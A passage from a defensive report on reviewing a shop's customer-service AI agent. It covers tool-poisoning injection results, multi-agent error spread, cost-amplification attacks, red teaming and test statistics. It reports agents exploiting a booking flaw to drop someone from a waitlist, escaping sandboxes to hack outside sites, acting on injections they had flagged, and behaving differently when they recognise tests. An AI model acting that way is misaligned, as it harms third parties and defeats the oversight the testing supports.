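| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | Files, 65% | 96.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7% | Files, 64% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | Files, 65% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | Files, 65% | 91.8% |
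| QwQ 32B | 81.7% | Files, 62% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3% | Running commands, 15% | 98.0% |

The last column matters because a user who gets the summary she asked for has little reason to suspect an attack. A filter between the user and the model cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o only to 84.4%, and the rate against Gemini rose slightly. Attacks worked more often when the poisoned tool was one the agent already had (95.2%) than when it was new (82.8%), which is a problem for anyone who checks tools only when installing them.

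These percentages can only be approximate. Liu and colleagues report five runs per test case, so a category needs at least eight cases to produce a figure of 98%. Five of the six categories contain such a figure, which would together require at least 40 cases, but the study has 32. The models tested are also old.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 newer models against 45 attacks in 12 setups. Eleven of the setups were toolkits, and one connected directly to a model's API. Each agent had access to a planted secret, five legitimate tools and a malicious tool server. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 12.4%.

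The researchers usually counted an attack as successful if the agent made the harmful call. They confirmed that the secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. That number understates the danger, because about half of them used dummy tools that recorded the call and sent nothing. A real attacker's tool would have sent the data.

The newer results also complicate the May paper's suggestion that capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more thoroughly. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's capability, so the shop needs results for the particular model it plans to use. It should also check the tool calls, because in four of the ten successful attacks on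 Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection in writing and then made the harmful call anyway.

Toolkits offered almost no protection. None of the 12 setups checked tool descriptions for suspicious content or compared them with earlier versions. Attacks succeeded less often against Pydantic AI (16.6%), mostly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of them. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five. A team can't assume that someone else in the supply chain is protecting against these attacks.

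### Checking a component before and after installation

The reviewer can start by listing every component, including the model, with its publisher, its exact version and the person who approved it. Eight of the 18 model names in the July tests had no date, so the same name could later refer to an updated model. The shop should use a dated version if the provider offers one.

Someone should read each tool's full description, including the notes on its inputs, and translate any part in another language. Attacks that combined Chinese or German text with a claim about compliance succeeded 66% of the time in the July tests. A simple scanner can help, but the one Shaikh and Montaruli tried caught only 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

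For an agent with five tools, a safer option is to write the tool descriptions in-house. The shop then writes two sentences about parcel tracking and gives the model those instead of the vendor's text. The tool's answers can still contain hostile instructions, so the software should accept only expected values, such as a date and a delivery status.

Pinning a package doesn't control a tool that runs on the vendor's own server, since the vendor can still change it. The shop can save the approved description and have its software block the tool if the text changes. That catches a rug pull in the description, but not a change in the tool's code. To check for a code change in the mail tool, the reviewer could send a test message and look for an extra recipient in the mail service's delivery records. Automating this check to run every day would take little effort.

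A team that pins component versions and never updates them misses security fixes, so someone has to review new versions regularly and decide which to approve.

### How one agent's mistake becomes another's input

Suppose the shop divides the work among three agents. One summarizes the customer's email, another looks up the order, and a third issues the refund. If the customer writes "your colleague said the return was fine" and the first agent summarizes this as "return approved", the refund agent receives a false statement from a source it normally relies on.

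The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which such errors spread through a whole system:

1. Agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out actions pass tasks to one another and choose tools without strong checks.
2. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes them plan the same work repeatedly and hand over vague subtasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources.
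3. Some parts fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented results, which other agents accept as true.
4. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back.
5. Those instructions take over another agent. Because the agents trust one another's messages, false information spreads further and the compromised agent gains access to sensitive documents.

No single safeguard covers the whole sequence. A limit on repeated planning could stop it at the second step, a check on results at the third, and an approved list of tools at the fourth.

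Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how far one false statement spreads between agents. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of six popular toolkits, it spread to every agent, even where one of them was a reviewer. In the sixth, it spread to 89% of agents on average.

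This is a severe test, since agents are supposed to trust their instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim into a message between agents, it rarely affected the final result. But rewording the claim to sound like company policy raised its success rate to 85–100% in five toolkits and 32–52% in the sixth. The shop's summarizing agent could accidentally produce that sort of wording, such as "return approved".

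How far an error spread also depended on which agent it started in. In two toolkits where a central agent directs the others, an error in the central agent reached every agent, while an error in a worker reached only 10% to 16% of agents on average.

The researchers model the spread with two numbers. Let *β* be the chance that an agent picks up an error from another agent's message, and *δ* the chance that it drops an error it has picked up. If *n* agents all read one another's messages, a small error tends to grow when

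*β*(*n* − 1) > *δ*.

For five such agents, the fitted values were *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025, so the left side was 1.48, about 59 times the right. But these values come from a test with a meaningless codeword, so they measure how readily agents repeat text, not how readily they believe it.

The shop's three agents form a one-way chain, so an error can't circulate and grow. This kind of threshold therefore gives no warning, even though an error can still reach the last agent. The fitted *β* for a chain was 0.92, so an error would survive two handovers about 85% of the time.

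### Are linked agents really less reliable?

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that an error did much less damage when only one agent received it than when every agent did. Using three Qwen models, they had groups of agents answer questions that required facts from several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent received the same error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

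Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a particular statement, while Yu and colleagues checked whether the final answer was right. These measures can differ because an agent can adopt a false statement without getting the answer wrong. The contrast in the second study also suggests that agents should be able to check summaries against the original sources. A refund agent that reads the original email and order record has a chance to notice a bad summary, but if the order record itself is wrong, adding more agents to read it won't help.

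*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with groups across 260 configurations. It reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator. These figures estimate extra computing work from the tokens in the agents' records, not failure rates. Groups failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

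The effect depended heavily on the task. A coordinated group did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. Groups did 39% to 70% worse at a planning task where each step depended on the last. Handling a refund is more like the planning task, so the shop has little reason to expect better decisions from three agents. Using a separate model to read hostile email can still be worthwhile for security, as long as ordinary code checks its output.

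### Checking what agents hand over

For each handover, the reviewer should identify what the receiving agent accepts without checking. The form that limits prompt injection can also replace free-text summaries between agents. If the form lists a return as approved, it must include an approval number that the payment software can look up. The code should reject a form with a missing or impossible value instead of letting the next agent guess.

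When agents have to exchange free text, a program can check individual claims. Xie and colleagues built one that splits each message into separate statements, compares them with confirmed facts and sends contradictions back for correction. On average, it kept the planted error out of 89% to 94% of final results, depending on how strict it was. When agents were asked to review their own messages instead, the error stayed out of 32%.

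The program had to be able to block messages. When the researchers left the checks running but removed the blocking, only 3% of final results were free of the error, about the same as with no protection. Protection also used more tokens. Each usable, error-free result took about 21,000 tokens in the most efficient mode and 58,000 in the strictest, compared with 13,000 for self-review. For a support agent with a few fixed fields, ordinary code does the same job with very little compute.

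### Why a limit on requests doesn't limit the bill

Adding checks and agents increases token use, and most providers charge by the token. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, groups of agents used between 58% and 515% more tokens than a single agent.

OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption covers large bills, outages and outsiders who send enough queries to build a copy of the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time. This helps against a flood of messages but doesn't control the cost of each one.

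Assume a price of $3 per million tokens and count only the text that goes into the model. The kettle refund takes four model calls. At 3,000 tokens each, it costs 3.6 cents, and 10,000 such emails cost $360. Now suppose that an email sets off 40 calls of 50,000 tokens each:

40 × 50,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $6.

Ten thousand of those cost $60,000. Both cases involve the same number of customer requests, so a monthly quota of 10,000 requests would allow either bill.

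Long tasks are expensive because the software sends the whole context again at each step. If the context starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *r*, then *n* calls process

*nc* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *c* = 3,000 and *r* = 2,000, ten calls cost 36 cents and forty calls cost $5.04. Four times as many calls cost 14 times as much. Providers often give a discount on repeated text, which would lower these figures, but they usually charge more for the text the model writes.

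### Loops, retries and deliberate waste

This can happen without anyone attacking the shop. If the agent emails a customer who is on holiday, her automatic reply arrives as a new message. The agent answers it, and the two programs can keep replying to each other all night. Each exchange is short, so a limit on the length of one task wouldn't stop it.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failure. If the payment tool tries a request three times, the agent calls the tool three times, and the mail queue runs the whole task three times, a request that keeps failing will be attempted 27 times.

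A tool can keep an agent making calls even when its results are accurate. *OverServe* (2026) describes a tool that correctly reports whether one set of records has caught up with another while updates keep arriving. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to check the status, which the paper counts as an 8.4-fold amplification. The shop's agent could similarly keep checking a parcel that stays "in transit".

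An attacker can deliberately drive up an agent's spending. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the text that a tool server sends to draw agents into long chains of calls. The agents still completed their tasks, so a user would have noticed little, but the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times. Capping the length of each model response doesn't prevent this, because the cost builds up over many calls.

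That figure is the maximum from attacks optimized by a search program. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) summarizes a test closer to real use, in which a malicious add-on made an OpenClaw agent consume six to seven times as many tokens. At that rate, the shop's $360 would become about $2,300. The paper also notes that a tool's output becomes part of the text the provider bills for, so the shop should cut overlong results before they enter the context window.

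### Setting caps that stop the agent

Each cap misses something, so the shop needs several. The settings below assume that a normal day costs about $12.

| Cap | Possible setting | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per email | 80,000, or 24 cents | A loop within one case | Many separate emails |
| Time per email | 5 minutes | Endless waiting for a tool | A fast, expensive loop |
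| Money per customer per day | $1 | An exchange with an automatic reply | One person with many addresses |
| Money per day for all customers | $50 | Anything the other caps missed | Waste below $50 |

The spending caps should cover fees for paid tools as well as the model. Ordinary software has to enforce every cap, since an agent stuck in a loop may never act on an instruction to stop. A billing alert isn't enough, because it might arrive when nobody is available to respond.

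Before each model call, the software should reserve the most that the call could cost and refuse the call if the remaining budget is too small. If it only adds up costs afterwards, 100 tasks running at once could all pass the budget check and overspend. The reviewer can test whether the limit stops the agent by using a fake tool that always returns "try again later".

The daily cap creates a new vulnerability, because fifty fake customers spending $1 each could use up the budget and shut down the agent. If the agent shuts down, the remaining emails should go to staff. The software also has to record what the agent finished before it stopped. If the cap interrupts the kettle case after the refund but before the email, restarting the task could pay the customer twice, unless the payment software rejects the duplicate refund.

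## How are these risks tested, and what does a passed test show?

To test an agent, a team usually sets up the conditions for one particular failure in a place where it can't hurt anyone, runs the agent, and checks whether the failure happens. For example, a reviewer can interrupt a payment task on purpose, then check the payment records to see whether the agent paid the customer twice. If the failure happens, the team knows the agent can fail in that way. A passed test may show a lot or almost nothing, depending on how the team chose the cases and how many it ran.

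### One test, from start to finish

A risk like "the agent might overspend" is too vague to test. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) build each test case from a specific harmful outcome, a starting state, and a program that checks afterward whether the outcome occurred.

The shop could write such a case about the customer it owes $260 for a coffee machine. The harmful outcome is that the agent refunds more than $200 on one order without a person's approval. For the starting state, the tester creates a customer, a $260 order and an email saying that the machine leaks. The checking program adds up all refunds on the order and looks for an approval.

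The agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment in which its actions can't affect real systems. The sandbox's tools have to work, because an agent that gets an error from a half-built refund tool will never get as far as splitting the payment. Feng and colleagues gave their agents a working mail server, bank, code store, messaging service and search engine, and started every run with fresh copies. The shop needs only an order database full of invented customers, a simulated payment service, a mail server that delivers nothing, and saved copies of suppliers' pages. It should reset everything between runs, since a refund left over from one run would distort the next.

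After a run, the tester checks what changed. Feng and colleagues check the final state of the environment first, then the tool calls, and they check the agent's reply only when the reply itself is harmful, such as when it reveals a password. The final state comes first because a tool call can fail and a reply can be false. For the coffee machine, the tester relies on the payment records, even if the agent writes that it has passed the case to a colleague.

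Some harm doesn't change the final state. If the agent opens another customer's order and does nothing with it, the database looks the same as before, so the tester has to check the agent's trajectory.

Harm and task success need separate scores, as in the privacy study by the Singapore and South Korean institutes. An agent that hands the coffee machine case to staff has done its job safely. If it pays $200 and then $60, the customer is happy but the agent has failed the safety check. If it pays $210 through another flaw and then stops, it has failed both the task and the safety check. A run that crashes before the agent does anything should be counted separately.

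The checking program also needs to be tested. The tester can give it one record with a split refund and one with a proper handover, and see whether it tells them apart. The tester then runs the agent on the case many times, because the agent can act differently on the same email.

### Who chooses the next case?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases prepared before testing begins. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) compares it to an exam with an answer key. Benchmarks work well for failures the team can foresee and allow a fair comparison between two versions of an agent.

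In red teaming, a tester tries to make the system fail, choosing each message after seeing the last reply. In automated red teaming, an attacking model writes a message, scores the agent's response and tries again with a better message. The company Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's customer service chatbot this way, using a program that kept refining its messages until the replies became unsafe or misleading.

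Human testers are slower than an automated program but have knowledge that it lacks. IMDA suggests mixing subject specialists, AI specialists and ordinary users. In its 2024 exercise, experts from nine Asian countries tested models in their own languages and found cultural bias in everyday use as well as under hostile questioning.

| Method | Risks it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past emails | Misread orders, wrong refunds, needless lookups | Requests that no customer has made yet |
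| Replaying known attacks | An old weakness that returns after an update | Any new attack |
| Automated red teaming | Prompt injection, and users who rephrase after a refusal | Tricks that the attacking model doesn't think of |
| Human red teaming | Fraud that exploits the shop's own refund rules | Whatever the testers lack the time or knowledge to try |

IMDA suggests that an organization without the resources to build a benchmark can use red teaming instead. Red teaming is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it won't give the shop an error rate. If two testers spend a week looking for wrong refunds and find nine, the shop has nine problems to fix but can't estimate how many of next month's 10,000 emails the agent will mishandle.

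### Singapore's Starter Kits

IMDA's kit, published in January 2026, is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications for five risks before release. A team picks the relevant risks, sets a passing mark for each, runs the tests, and then decides whether the application has passed and what to fix.

| Risk | What the kit tests | A version for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Knowledge of the application's own field, and questions outside it | Ask about a warranty that the shop doesn't offer |
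| Bias in decision making | Results across groups, and the same request with one attribute changed | Send one complaint in fluent and in broken English, and compare the refunds |
| Undesirable content | What harmful text appears, and how easily | Provoke the agent with an abusive complaint |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data appears, and how easily | Ask what the shop pays for a kettle |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Hide a command in a delivery note |

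For undesirable content and data leakage, the kit also checks whether the application has become so cautious that it stops being helpful.

Most of these tests judge only the application's output. The kit adds component tests, which examine one part alone or compare results with that part switched on and off. If the shop turns off its filter for hostile emails and the attacks succeed no more often, the filter was adding no protection against those attacks. Component tests can also find faults behind correct answers. An agent might read the wrong returns policy and still pay the right refund for a kettle because the two policies agree about kettles, but it would get a toaster refund wrong because they differ there.

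The kit sets no universal passing mark. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the report on a pilot that informed the kit, notes that a clinical application has a lower tolerance for error than a customer service chatbot. The chatbot's higher tolerance may not suit the shop's agent, which does customer service but also has access to a payment system.

IMDA wrote the January kit mainly for applications that produce text, such as question-answering and summarizing tools, and left agents for later. None of the kit's five risks is about excessive permissions or runaway spending. On October 14, 2026, IMDA launched a separate kit for agents. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the agent kit has four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyze results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

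The newer kit examines how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. It checks, among other things, which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Chee also describes a case in which someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. That agent could have passed a test that looked only for a successful booking.

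A company that wants to hire an outside tester can choose from five firms that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited. AsiaOne reports that the accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing, so the company should ask whether a firm is accredited to test agents that use tools.

### Two systems that write their own tests

Writing test cases by hand is slow, and two papers from 2026 describe ways to automate most of the work. Their results also show how easy it is to misread a test score.

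Feng and colleagues had a program collect about 800 research papers and sort their contents into 124 kinds of risk, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment. They combined these into 39,078 possible harmful outcomes, then filtered those down to 1,600 scenarios. A model wrote the starting state and checking program for each scenario. Each has an ordinary version with no attacker, one with a hostile user who can send up to ten messages, and one in which the attacker can also alter what the tools return.

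| Agent software | Ordinary task completed | Harm from a hostile user | Harm from a hostile user and altered tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Average | 70.5% | 90.6% | 93.9% |

These alarming numbers describe agents under determined attack and aren't estimates of harm in everyday use. They aren't a ranking of models either, because the same agent software can run different models. None of the five models named in the paper comes from Anthropic, so the Claude Code row is weak evidence about Claude.

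The first two columns of results measure different things. An ordinary task succeeds only if every part of it is right, while an attack succeeds with a single harmful act. The paper attributes the 20-point gap between the columns to the attacker's ability to adapt, but that doesn't follow from this comparison. To measure how much adapting helps, the researchers would have to run the same attacks with fixed messages.

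OpenClaw looks the safest, but its score is also misleading. Crashed runs count as harmless, and the paper reports that OpenClaw had more crashes. These crashes would also lower its score on ordinary tasks, which weakens the paper's argument that more capable agents are easier to attack.

The other system, by Kumar and colleagues, needs only a description of the agent. It wrote 840 scenarios, 120 for each of seven risk areas. The researchers ran them against their restaurant receptionist and a three-agent stock-advice system, using four older and mostly small models. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each conversation on five to seven yes-or-no criteria.

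The stock system had an average privacy risk score of 65 out of 100, compared with 37.5 for the receptionist. The paper takes the stock system's higher scores as a sign that several agents together present a larger target. That may be true, but the two systems also have different jobs, tools and data, so the experiment can't show which of these differences raised the scores.

Crashes distort this study as well. One of the four models kept failing with technical errors in the stock system's access-control tests, and the researchers recorded its risk as zero. This lowered the average risk for that area from 15 to 11.25.

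### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the shop draws *n* emails at random from real use, and the agent handles each once without failing. How high could the failure rate still be?

If the agent fails on a share *p* of emails and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

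For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. That gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. IMDA's kit suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are sensible for finding common problems, but 200 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. For the shop, that would be 150 emails a month.

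The kit underestimates what rare failures require. In a footnote it puts the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000. With that many, the chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

Running the agent 3,000 times is affordable. At the earlier price of $3 per million tokens, the input for 3,000 emails like the kettle complaint costs $108. The median run in the study by Feng and colleagues used 155,000 input tokens, so 3,000 runs of that size would cost about $1,400. The actual cost would be higher because a few very long runs raise the average above the median.

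The rule has conditions that teams often break:

- The runs must be independent. Running 30 emails 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but only 30 emails. If each email either always fails or never does, the bound is 3/30, or 10%.
- The team must fix the number of runs in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 emails cleanly. If the team makes ten trivial changes and tries again with new emails after each, the chance that at least one attempt comes out clean is about 40%.
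- A repaired agent needs new emails. Someone who has just fixed the agent's mistakes on one set will naturally see it do well on that set.
- The result applies to one version. If the shop changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the old runs no longer support the claim.

The data are still useful after a failure. With one failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*, so the shop would need about 4,700 or 6,300 runs, respectively, to support the same claim. A good agent can easily have a failure or two, since an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

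### Why the rule doesn't work against attackers

The calculation assumes that next month's emails will resemble the test emails. This is roughly true for ordinary errors, because the shop's choice of test emails doesn't affect what honest customers write.

If 3,000 known attacks all fail, the 0.1% upper bound on the success rate applies to further attacks drawn at random from the same collection. An attacker has no reason to draw from that collection and will try something else, then adjust it based on the agent's replies. This is why Claude Fable 5.1 did so much better against Gray Swan's replayed attacks than against an attack program that had practiced.

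Red teaming by people or programs that adapt their attacks is better evidence, although it doesn't produce a failure rate either. The shop might learn that two experienced testers who had read the agent's instructions spent five days trying to get another customer's address and failed. It can reasonably conclude that an attacker with less skill and less time would probably fail too, but a more skilled or patient one might succeed. A report that red teaming found no vulnerabilities should therefore state who the testers were, what they knew and how long they had.

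Dishonest customers fall in between. Most will tell the usual lies, which a sample of old claims represents fairly well. But once a story that works spreads, the shop may receive it two hundred times in a week.

### When a model does the grading

Reading 3,000 trajectories at two minutes each would take 100 hours, so teams often have a model grade them. IMDA warns that these grading models can grade the same text differently, give longer answers higher grades, and share the weaknesses of the model under test. IMDA advises having experts check a sample.

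Kumar and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 200 responses per system. The judge and the graders agreed well on high scores and less well on borderline cases. Beyond that sample, people reviewed mainly the conversations that the judge had scored as risky, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch harm that the judge missed.

Guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe text or behavior, can miss many unsafe cases. Feng and colleagues used their own test records to evaluate several of these models. LlamaGuard3 caught 25.8% of the unsafe cases, Qwen3Guard 46.8% and AgentDoG 74.2%. But AgentDoG was right about only 49% of all cases, so it also raised many false alarms.

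Training Qwen3Guard on data from the same test system raised the share of unsafe cases it caught to 90.3% and its accuracy to 93.0%. On a different test, R-Judge, the retrained model caught 77.9% of unsafe cases, and its accuracy was only 61.7%. A judge that does well on one set of agent records may do much worse on the shop's.

This changes the 3/*n* rule. If the judge catches a share *r* of failures and reports none in *n* runs, the upper bound becomes

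*p* ≈ 3/(*rn*).

If the judge caught 46.8% of bad runs, as Qwen3Guard did, 3,000 runs without an alarm would support a claim of about 1 failure in 470. That is less than half as strong as the claim they would support if the judge caught every bad run. To estimate *r*, the share of bad runs the judge catches, the shop can create a hundred bad runs, mix them with good ones and count how many of the bad ones the judge flags. The estimate will be too high if the invented failures are more obvious than real ones.

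Ordinary code should do as much of the grading as possible. It can compare a refund with the order or a recipient with a list, and it gives the same answer every time, though that answer can be wrong. In the study by Feng and colleagues, models wrote the checking programs, and the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary task can fail because of a faulty program or starting state. The system also didn't run the checking program when the attacking model reported that its attack had failed, so it would miss any harm the attacker hadn't noticed. The shop can easily avoid this by checking every run.

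### Test customers who are too easy

Replaying a customer's emails isn't enough to test a conversation with several messages, because the customer's second message answered what a staff member had written, not what the agent wrote. Teams therefore use a model to play the customer. Without specific instructions, the model may write complete, polite messages with one request and the right order number, whereas real customers forget the number, complain about two things at once, or reply to a months-old email.

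Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of emails that include an order number and 3% of those that don't. If 2% of simulated customers leave out the order number, the measured failure rate is about 0.16%. If 30% of real customers leave it out, the true rate is about 0.97%, six times as high. The shop should compare simulated and real messages on simple features like length, missing details and number of requests, and adjust the simulated mix to match the real one before relying on the measured rate.

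Public test sets also become less useful over time. Developers can train against them, either deliberately or because the cases end up in the training text, and attackers move on to methods that the sets don't contain. IMDA tells readers to look for benchmarks newer than its own list. Even the system by Feng and colleagues, which can keep adding risks from new papers, creates a category only after finding at least five papers or attack scenarios, so it won't include a trick invented last week. Private cases based on the shop's own orders and refund rules are less likely to end up in a model's training data, and the shop can keep some of them back for the final test.

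### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects signs that it is in a test. Its training text includes writing about AI testing, and a customer called Test User with order number 12345 and a password in the delivery notes looks much like the setups described there. If caution usually followed such cues in its training, the model will act more cautiously in the test than it would with a real customer, even without any plan to deceive.

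The effect can also go the other way. A model that treats the situation as make-believe may do things it wouldn't do to a real person, which is one possible explanation for the UK institute's incident. So the shop can't just assume that its tests understate the risk and add a safety margin.

To check whether the model behaves differently when a test looks artificial, the tester can run the same 500 cases twice, once with obviously fake names and records and once with ones that closely resemble the shop's own, and compare the failure rates. If the rates differ a lot, the model is responding to the setting, and the artificial version is a poor guide to its behavior in real use. If the provider shows the model's reasoning, the tester can also count the runs in which the model mentions a test and look at them separately. A model that never mentions a test may still be reacting to the same cues,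 so the best check is to compare the sandbox results with a small, closely watched trial on real emails.

### Tests that reach real systems

A realistic test can cause harm if the agent escapes its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and software, to complete a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that some of their agents had also hacked other organizations, according to Chee.

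The shop's agent is much less capable of breaking out of its test environment, and a careless setup is more likely to cause trouble. A developer might copy the live configuration into the test and forget to replace the payment key, so that the agent refunds real customers. Or the test database might contain real email addresses, so that the agent sends 3,000 people an apology for a product they never bought.

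The test environment should contain no live keys or real addresses, and its network should block every outside connection except the one to the model. Before the first run, the tester can try to open an outside website and send an email from inside the sandbox to confirm that both fail. Someone should watch the tests and be able to stop them, especially during red teaming, which tries to make the agent misbehave.

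### Evidence for a wrong refund and for a mass leak

The shop's two standard worries, a wrong $45 refund and a large batch of order histories sent to a stranger, need entirely different evidence.

Wrong refunds are common enough that a random sample can measure how often they happen. The shop draws 3,000 emails at random from the past year, so that the Christmas rush is included. It replaces the personal details and runs each email once in the sandbox. A program then compares the agent's refund with the one that staff paid at the time. People read only the cases where the two differ, some of which will be the staff's mistakes.

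Suppose they find six wrong refunds. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.2%, or 20 wrong refunds a month, which costs $900. With six failures, the 95% upper bound is about 11.8/*n*, or 0.4%, so the monthly cost could plausibly be as high as $1,800. The test gives good evidence about a frequent minor failure, and a few weeks of live trial would improve that evidence. The test doesn't cover a faulty batch of kettles that nobody has sold yet, so the shop still needs its daily limit.

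The limit for the mass leak is once in ten years, or once in 1.2 million emails at 10,000 emails a month. Showing this by the same method would take 3.6 million clean runs. Even at 3.6 cents each, they would cost about $130,000, more than twice the $54,000 cleanup. The result would also apply only to ordinary mail, not to an attacker.

The shop should instead test the limit that is meant to make the leak impossible. A tester sends requests straight to the order system, with no model involved. Some requests pair an order number with the wrong customer or no customer, and others use malformed numbers or expired permissions. The system should refuse all of them. Because it is ordinary code, it will keep refusing them unless somebody changes something, and the shop can rerun all the tests automatically after every change.

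Next, the tester replaces the model with a short script that behaves as badly as possible. The script requests every order in the database and tries to email whatever it gets to an outside address. This measures what a successful attack on the model could obtain, not how often attacks succeed. If the script gets only one customer's record and can send it only to that customer, the limit works against every call the script made. If it gets 4,000 records, a successful attack on the model could get them too, so clean runs with the real model are not enough evidence of safety, however many there are.

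Human red teamers can then look for routes that the script doesn't cover, such as the logs, the searchable archive or the notes on a product page. The shop should also stage a leak of invented records and measure how long it takes someone to notice and shut the agent down. In an hour, the agent might leak a dozen records or the whole database, depending on how many lookups per minute the order system allows.

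## How does the review compare with a security review of a public API?

Among companies' existing release procedures, the closest match to an agent review is the security review of a public API, meaning one that people outside the company can call over the internet. A team can reuse much of that review for the agent's tools, but it hardly covers the model. Suppose the shop has a public API that lets a parcel-tracking app look up a customer's orders and start a return. The app's requests and the agent's tool calls reach the same order database and payment software, so many of the same checks apply.

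### The two reviews, step by step

An API review usually has about ten steps, including a threat model (a structured list of who might attack the system and how) and a penetration test (specialists try to break in with the owner's permission).

| Step | For the shop's public API | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every address that accepts requests, every version still running, and its owner | Also list the model version, instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes |
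| Data-flow diagram | Draw where each piece of data comes from and goes | Also draw whose text enters the context window, and which tools can send data out afterwards |
| Threat model | Ask who might attack each connection, and how | Also ask what the agent could do wrong with no attacker |
| Access tests | Log in as one customer and request another's order | Send the same request straight to the lookup tool, then ask the agent for the order by email |
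| Abuse and load tests | Send thousands of requests and see whether the limits hold | Also try endless loops, split refunds and repeated false claims |
| Penetration test | Try to break in | Also try to persuade the model, over several messages |
| Fixes | Correct the code and repeat the failed test | Limit the tool in code where possible, then repeat the attack many times |
| Sign-off | A manager accepts the remaining flaws | Named owners also accept an estimated rate of mistakes |
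| Staged release | Send a small share of requests to the new version | Also start the agent with few powers and add more later |
| Monitoring | Watch for errors, refused requests and odd traffic | Also read a sample of trajectories |

The data-flow diagram can be simple. Tekunda, a consultancy, recommends one page for each AI feature, stating what triggers the feature, which fields it sends, where they go, how long the recipient keeps them and how an administrator can switch the feature off. To complete the page, the shop would have to ask its model provider how long it keeps customers' emails.

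The access tests should come before any testing of the model. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a successful injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. A reviewer can therefore treat the model as an untrusted outside program, like the tracking app.

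### A programme that reviews both

Salesforce reviews both APIs and agents for AgentExchange, its marketplace for other companies' add-ons. Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) sets the same general requirements for both, and additional ones for agents.

Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* estimates that a first review takes roughly four to six weeks. Staff spend one or two weeks checking that the submission is complete and three or four testing it. A product that fails can't go on the marketplace. If the code needs fixing, the company has to submit a new version, start a new review and pay for the retest, according to Salesforce's *AgentExchange Security Review Stages*.

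Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* gives an example much like the kettle shop, in which an agent looks up a shopper's order. The customer first proves who she is with a one-time password emailed to her. The software then stores her customer number where her messages can't change it, and the lookup tool makes the same ownership check that the shop needs. Salesforce requires these precautions because customer-facing agents run their tools under the agent's own identity, which is how confused deputies arise.

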